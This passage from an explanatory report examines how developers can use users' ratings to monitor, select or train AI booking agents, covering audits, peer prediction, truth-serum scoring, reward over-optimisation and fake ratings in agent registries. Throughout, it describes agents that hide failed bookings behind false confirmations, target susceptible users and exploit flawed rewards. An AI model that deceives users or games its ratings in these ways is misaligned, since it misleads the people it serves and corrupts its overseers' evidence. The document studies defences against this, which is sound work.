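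Gao and colleagues also suggest letting the chance of an audit depend on the report, which could save a lot of money. Suppose the developer audits only when a user disputes a confirmation. It pays 60 cents for "good", $9 for a "bad" that the airline's records support, and nothing for a "bad" that is wrong. A user who phones the airline and reports honestly gains 62 cents on average, after subtracting 50 cents for the call. Writing "good" without phoning earns 60 cents, and writing "bad" without phoning earns 55 cents on average. If everyone phones, the developer audits about 6% of confirmed bookings and pays each user $1.12 on average.

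This works because a phone call can reveal the failure. For work that users can't check, such as a tax return, the developer also has to audit results that the users are happy with.

### Does adding peer prediction reduce the number of audits?

Gao and colleagues prove that, for the rules they examined, using peer prediction instead of flat pay for the bookings the developer doesn't audit never reduces the number of audits needed, and can increase it. These rules include Correlated Agreement and the robust BTS. The proof excludes the original peer prediction rule because it requires the developer to know the prior, and the original BTS because it needs a very large group.

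The market where half of the agents sound confident shows why. Suppose users again spend 50 cents' worth of time to learn the result, and the developer multiplies the multi-task payments by ten. On audited bookings, the developer uses the same formula but compares the user's reports with true outcomes instead of a peer's reports. Honest users then average $2.69 per audited booking, while users who judge by the agent's tone average $0.

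| Payment for bookings without an audit | Honest users | Users who all go by tone | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Same for both | Same for both | 19% |
| Multi-task rule | $0.65 | $5.00 | 69% |

With flat pay, the audits only have to cover the 50 cents. With peer prediction, they also have to make up for the extra $4.35 that users can earn on each of the other bookings by judging from tone.

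The proof sets a demanding standard, that no group of users could do better by all relying on a signal that takes little effort to get. Peer prediction might still be useful if users are unlikely to all rely on such a signal. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared payment rules by how much each had to pay raters for a given level of effort. In its simulations, 50 raters each judged 50 tasks and earned more for outscoring more of the others. At a moderate level of effort, Correlated Agreement did almost as well as auditing half of the tasks. Paying for matching answers, or paying more for matches on rare answers, did better than auditing 60%.

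These results favour peer prediction partly because the simulated raters answered more randomly when they made less effort, which made their answers less likely to match. Users who make little effort to check a booking agent's work still read its closing message, so a persuasive message can lead them all to make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues also assumed that raters honestly report what they observe. Their findings give a developer reason to try peer prediction where careless raters would make unrelated mistakes.

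### When some users notice

An agent rarely deceives everyone. In the market with hidden failures, 15% of an unreliable agent's users report "bad", compared with 10% of a reliable agent's. BTS can use this difference because it rewards answers that are more common than users forecast.

If users know how the market works, including how often agents hide failures, they forecast on average that 10.5% of reports will be "bad". With many users, the answer scores are as follows.

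| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent that hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting "bad" | 10% | 15% |
| Answer score for "bad" | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Answer score for "good" | +0.01 | −0.05 |

A user who has caught the agent in a false confirmation knows that the right-hand column applies, so they expect a much higher score for reporting "bad". The old peer prediction scores would have charged that user 9 cents for the same honest report. The surprisingly popular rule would also flag the agent, although 85% of its users are satisfied. This is the best case for using truthful elicitation against a manipulative agent, because an informed minority can outweigh an uninformed majority.

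However, enough users have to notice. An unreliable agent fails 70% of its users, and at least one in seven of those must find out for it to receive more "bad" reports than a reliable agent. If only one in ten find out, 7% of reports are "bad", which is fewer than users forecast. BTS then gives "bad" an answer score of −0.33 and "good" a score of +0.03, penalising the few users who uncovered the deception and rewarding those who fell for it. An agent trained on the ratings gains from every additional user it deceives, so it would have a reason to reduce the number who find out.

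Users' forecasts also have to be up to date. If users still forecast as they did before agents began hiding failures, they predict on average that 16% of reports on the unreliable agent will be "bad". Only 15% are, so the agent passes under the surprisingly popular rule. The developer also needs about 400 ratings for an 80% chance of telling a 15% share of "bad" reports from a forecast of 10.5%.

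BTS is therefore most useful against clumsy or recent deception. It could help when an agent sends false confirmations both to frequent flyers, who check their bookings, and to tourists, who don't. But if the agent learns to deceive only the tourists, as the simulated therapist learned to single out susceptible users, the frequent flyers will have no false confirmations to report.

### Peer prediction between AI models

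Peer prediction has had some success against deception when the reporters are AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* tested its scheme on such models, using a separate model as the expert, which scores each answer by how much it helps predict the other answers.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive. Using 120,000 pairs of answers, they trained the damaged model to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on an ordinary AI judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

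A weak expert can be an advantage in peer prediction. AI judges did worse than guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what the other model wrote. A false answer therefore makes the expert's predictions worse and gets a lower score. The researchers saw the same trend with a model that had learned from training on human feedback to mislead people, which is closer to how a booking agent might learn to do so.

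The results varied a lot between pairs of models. When the expert had 360 million parameters, an honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored a deceptive copy on 80% of questions. When the expert had 3 billion parameters and the participants had 7 billion, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one only 44% of the time. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

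The method could also fail when there were many deceivers. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher against two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, prove that rewards based on AI agents' reports about one another can induce any behaviour the agents are capable of if rewards are free and unlimited, the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, and no two types have the same beliefs.

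Neither result shows that peer prediction can protect human raters. In both, the reward goes to the AI system that might deceive, which gives it a reason to be honest. In the booking market, the developer pays the users, and the agent gains from what they sincerely believe, even if it is false. The honest models in the experiments could also use their knowledge of mathematics or biology to contradict a false answer, whereas most travellers know only what the agent has told them about their booking. If the agent has deceived most of them, their reports resemble those of a group made up mostly of deceivers.

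The proof doesn't apply to users either. Rewarding people costs money. A traveller with a seat also believes the same things as one with a convincing false confirmation, so the designer can't tell them apart by their beliefs.

The scheme might work better if the raters were AI models that read the agent's log or looked up the reservation with the airline, since a false closing message wouldn't necessarily deceive them. The experiments didn't test this. But models trained on the same data as the agent might overlook the same failures, in which case their agreement would be no more reassuring than agreement among deceived users.

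## Should user judgments train agents, choose between them or only monitor them?

Payments can't reveal to users what a deceptive agent has hidden from them, but a developer can limit how much depends on users' ratings. One option is *monitoring*, in which the developer tracks the ratings of an agent already in use but doesn't use them to train it or to choose between agents. OpenAI used ratings of GPT-4o for training, selection and monitoring within a few weeks.

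Flaws in the ratings matter most in training, because training can make an agent that rarely tells users a failed booking went through do so routinely. Selection only chooses among existing agents, so if none of ten booking agents does this, the one with the highest ratings won't either. Monitoring doesn't reward any behaviour until the developer acts on the ratings. A developer who withdraws a version because its ratings fell is selecting between that version and the previous one.

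### Passing a test and training to pass it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on AI safety, uses invented numbers to show how choosing an AI with a test differs from training an AI to pass it. In the example, 90% of a developer's training methods produce a misaligned AI, meaning one that doesn't pursue the goals the developer intended. The test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries methods at random and keeps the first AI that passes, that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains an AI to pass, the chance is probably still 10%, because a misaligned AI needs only a small change to pass.

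The essay compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. The donor will probably find a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase, but will find someone who has looked up the translation if the phrase and the prize are on a poster.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, objects that training on a test can also make aligned AIs more common. Suppose it raises the aligned share from 10% to 60% but teaches every AI to pass. The test can no longer identify the aligned AIs, but the developer has a 60% chance of getting one, compared with 50% from using the test only for selection. Selection also takes more training runs, since only 18% of AIs pass in the essay's example and the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. According to the reply, one team's methods also tend to share the same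 weaknesses, so several failures in a row are a reason to expect more.

Whether to train on a rating therefore depends on how easily an agent can raise it without doing the job. For example, an agent trained on whether the airline had the traveller's reservation at check-in has few ways to score well other than making the reservation.

Selecting outputs with an imperfect reward can be as risky as training on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes *n* replies and an imperfect reward picks one. It used KL divergence to measure how far each method moved the replies from the original model's. Relative to that distance, reinforcement learning was slower to improve the replies and also slower to reach the point where optimizing the reward further made them worse.

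Selection is safer mainly because it can change an agent's replies only by a limited amount. Picking the best of ten replies shifts them by at most 1.4 on this scale, and picking the best of a thousand by at most 5.9, while training can keep changing them for as long as the developer allows.

Ratings that are good enough for selection may be unsuitable for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward that ranks every reply correctly is always the best for best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n replies. In training, the same reward can do worse than a less accurate one, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

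### Quality and appeal

Suppose an agent's score is the sum of its quality and its *appeal*, which here means anything that raises ratings without improving the outcome. Quality and appeal are independent and follow normal distributions. The highest of ten scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the top-rated agent raises quality by

1.54 × *V* / √(*V* + *A*),

where *V* is the variance of quality and *A* is the variance of appeal. If both are 1, quality rises by 1.09 standard deviations. If appeal has four times the variance of quality, the gain falls to 0.69, and the chosen agent's appeal is 2.75 above average on the same scale.

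Even badly flawed ratings are therefore useful for a single choice if appeal and quality are unrelated. But they may be negatively correlated, because hiding failures makes an agent more appealing and less useful. If appeal has four times the variance of quality and a correlation of −0.6 with it, picking the top-rated of ten agents lowers quality by an average of 0.19 standard deviations compared with picking at random.

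Suppose the developer then makes ten variants of the winner, picks the best-rated one and repeats. If the variants always differ as much in quality as in appeal, both keep rising by 1.09 per round. But quality tends to become harder to improve, since no agent can complete more than 100% of its bookings. So the table assumes that the standard deviation of quality halves after each round while the standard deviation of appeal stays the same.

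| Rounds of selection | Total gain in quality | Total gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 5.48 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 7.02 |

Quality has almost stopped improving by the third round, but the ratings keep rising by about 1.5 per round. Training is like a very large number of these rounds, each with a small step.

### How much training the ratings can support

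A developer can also over-optimize an agent on honest ratings if there are too few of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate that the greatest improvement pairwise comparisons can support grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If every comparison is relevant to the task, the limit is about 3.9 standard deviations of quality with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million.

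They also recommend stopping when the distance that training has moved the model roughly matches the natural logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, which is about 9 for 10,000 comparisons and 14 for a million. Stopping much earlier wastes information, and going much further risks fitting the model to errors in the ratings.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons between AI replies, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A large AI model both made the comparisons and provided the final measure of quality, so the experiment covered random errors but not raters whom the agent had misled. The stopping rule does not protect against mistakes that raters share.

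### How many ratings a comparison needs

Selection needs far fewer ratings than training, but more than many developers will have for each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

ratings of each, where *p* and *q* are the agents' success rates. For success rates of 90% and 85%, this gives the same 680 or so as for the freelancers with honest ratings. It takes only 200 to distinguish 90% from 80%, but more than 3,800 to distinguish 90% from 88%. Monitoring one agent takes fewer ratings. If a long record has established that an agent succeeds 90% of the time, about 320 new ratings are enough to detect a fall to 85%.

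These figures are for the case where every user responds. The table shows how the comparison between 90% and 85% changes when some users are more likely to respond than others.

| Who responds | "Good" ratings, better agent | "Good" ratings, worse agent | Ratings needed of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90% | 85% | 680 |
| 30% of satisfied users, 10% of disappointed ones | 96% | 94% | 1,700 |
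| 2% of satisfied users, 20% of disappointed ones | 47% | 36% | 300 |
| The same, but only 10% of the worse agent's disappointed users | 47% | 53% | No number is enough |

When mostly disappointed users respond, both agents get very low scores, but the developer can still tell which is better. The comparison takes fewer ratings, although the developer would need more than 6,000 users of each agent to get them. The case in the last row is more dangerous. If the worse agent's apologies lead half of the disappointed users who would have complained to say nothing, it gets the better score. With about 1,200 ratings of each agent, the developer would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in favour of the worse agent.

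### What companies do with ratings

Large companies usually combine ratings with data on users' behaviour, as Jackson and colleagues do when they train Composer on whether programmers keep its edits. Behavioural data is plentiful but hard to interpret. YouTube originally treated a click as a sign of satisfaction, then noticed that people clicked on one misleading video after another while looking for the match they wanted to see. It began counting the time people spent watching, but they sometimes regretted that time, so it added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars.

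Few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of training to check those predictions.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports results from a similar system. Meta asks people in randomly chosen viewing sessions how well a video matches their interests, and weights the answers to account for people who don't respond. Of the videos its older rules had identified as matching a person's interests, only 48.3% did. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Meta measured those gains with the same kind of survey it had used for training, so they show that people liked the videos more but don't establish whether the videos were better for them.

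Anthropic keeps one type of rating solely for monitoring. Its coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes asks users how the session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only the rating, treats it as a measure of satisfaction and can't use it to train models. Not training on the ratings removes any direct reward for pleasing the user at that moment. But if Anthropic chose between versions of the agent by their survey results, it would still favour those that please users.

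### Registries that anyone can rate in

Ratings can also help AI agents choose which other agents to hire. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries for this on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. One registry lists agents, another stores clients' ratings of them, and a third is for independent checks of the agents' work. The first two have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

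Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. They looked for evidence that the rater had paid for or used the agent. They also traced who first funded each rater's account and flagged raters who shared a funder as possibly coordinated.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
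| Raters flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that raters are colluding, because one company might open accounts for many real customers. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same labels, which Xiong and colleagues consider more typical of automated rating than of independent reviews.

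Honest ratings would also be hard to use, because the registry has no standard scale. Some clients rate from 0 to 5, others rate from 0 to 100, and a few enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Averaging a perfect 5 with an 80 out of 100 gives 42.5. A single extreme number can also move an average by any amount. Taking the median would prevent that, but a flood of fake accounts could still shift the result.

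An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. The standard warned that even this would only partly prevent fake ratings. In the version that Xiong and colleagues studied, any account can rate an agent except those of its owner and operators.

Little money is at stake so far. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it, and on each of the blockchains, at most 15% of registered agents had a valid listing and a working service. The danger will grow if buyers automate their decisions. As *AgentValve* (2026) points out, the registry doesn't limit how much a purchasing agent can lose by basing payments directly on scores. A buyer could set its own limit, for example by paying a new agent for one small task at a time.

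### Test questions for paid annotators

Companies that hire annotators often mix in questions they already know the answers to, and stop using people who get too many wrong. Suppose an annotator must get at least eight out of ten good-or-bad questions right. Someone who answers correctly 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, while someone who guesses has about a 5% chance.

If the company draws test questions at random from a market where 84% of bookings succeed, an annotator who always says "good" has a 79% chance of passing. If it instead uses five successes and five failures, that annotator always fails. The test should also include failures that the agent has tried to hide, since an annotator who believes the agent's closing message would otherwise pass.

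A developer can't do the same with ordinary users, because it would have to book some of them a trip it knew would fail. It can plant failures in the work that paid testers judge, but those testers can't tell whether a 5 a.m. departure suits someone else.

### Combining methods that work separately

A developer who wants to choose between agents could combine several methods that researchers or companies have already tried.

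| Step | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invite a random sample of users to respond | Meta surveys randomly chosen sessions | Other users need a separate way to complain |
| Pay for any answer, good or bad | Airbnb's coupon brought in more reviews and less favourable ones | About $6 per additional review |
| Keep answers away from the agent and its seller | Private scores of freelancers inflated once the site published the averages | Buyers can't read individual reviews |
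| Wait, then ask about a result the user can check | Shoppers' ratings of one chatbot fell sharply once they knew the result | Delay, and users who have left |
| Audit a random share of the answers | Audits of peer grading worked for three years in a large class | Staff time and access to records |
| Keep some answers out of training | YouTube checks its predictions this way | Less training data |

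The payment would probably have to be larger than Airbnb's. In a later version of their coupon study, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) report that the $25 offer raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%, while the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41. Their best guess is that the programme cost around $250,000, or about $6 per extra review. That is less than $25 presumably because many guests never used their coupons.

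But 63% of guests still left no review. If 37% of users respond and 90% of those report success, the true success rate could be from 33% to 96%. With a 90% response rate, the range is 81% to 91%. The coupon also attracted reviews from guests who had taken shorter and cheaper trips. Their reviews were more inflated than unpaid ones, so the same star rating corresponded to a worse stay.

Weighting can correct for some of the missing answers. *USM* (2024) describes a recommendation system that models which users submit a survey and adjusts for this when learning from the answers. Together with another correction, this reduced reports and dislikes by 1% to 2.27%. Weighting works only if the people who respond resemble non-respondents with the same characteristics in the developer's data.

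The audits do the most to protect against a deceptive agent. In the earlier example, one agent completed 85% of its bookings and admitted every failure, while the other completed 80% but got 95% "good" ratings by hiding most of its failures. If the developer checked 60 "good" reports for each, it would find no false ones for the first agent and nine or ten for the second, enough to reverse their ranking.

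Holding some answers out of training gives weaker protection. Those answers can reveal that a model has learned the quirks of particular raters, but not that an agent has misled all of them. It is better to hold out a different kind of evidence from the training signal, such as audit results.

Audits can't easily replace ratings in training because there are too few audits. Jackson and colleagues note that real-time training is noisy and needs large batches of data to make progress. A developer could train a model to predict audit results from the agent's log and use the predictions as a reward, but the agent might then learn to exploit the model's mistakes. To detect this, the developer would need fresh audits that are never used for training.

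Quick ratings are therefore best suited to monitoring, where a sudden change gives the developer reason to look more closely. Delayed answers from a random sample, corrected by audits, are good enough to choose between a few agents. For training, ratings should be only one part of the reward, and the developer should use evidence from outside training to decide whether to release a new version. Leaving users' reactions out of training entirely would lose a useful signal, since training on them nearly doubled one coding model's score in the Qwen Team's experiment.

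No published study appears to have tested all these steps together on an AI agent, and they could interfere with each other. Users who know the company audits some answers may check more carefully or decline the invitation. Paying for answers months after a trip may attract people who want the money but no longer remember what happened. A developer could check for such effects by adding one step at a time for a random half of the sample and auditing both halves.

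### Privacy and the burden on users

If the developer asks about only a random sample of errands, each user gets few questions. At one errand in twenty, someone who uses the agent once a week gets two or three questions a year. Claude Code lets users set how often its survey appears or turn it off, which is considerate but makes the sample less random.

Outcome questions and audits are more intrusive than a thumbs button, because the developer has to link each answer to a particular trip and may need to read the conversation or contact the airline. Anthropic asks for a Claude Code rating first and may then ask separately for permission to see the session's transcript, which it uploads only if the user agrees. It keeps those transcripts for up to six months and can't train on them.

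According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but may do so when a user sends feedback with the thumbs button. An employee who only wants to complain about a reply could therefore also share confidential work.

Asking for permission protects users but can bias the audit, because people with sensitive errands may refuse more often. The developer can compare ratings from users who agree and users who refuse. If the ratings differ, the audit results don't apply to everyone. Users would have less reason to refuse if the auditor only asked the airline whether a reservation exists, instead of reading the whole conversation.
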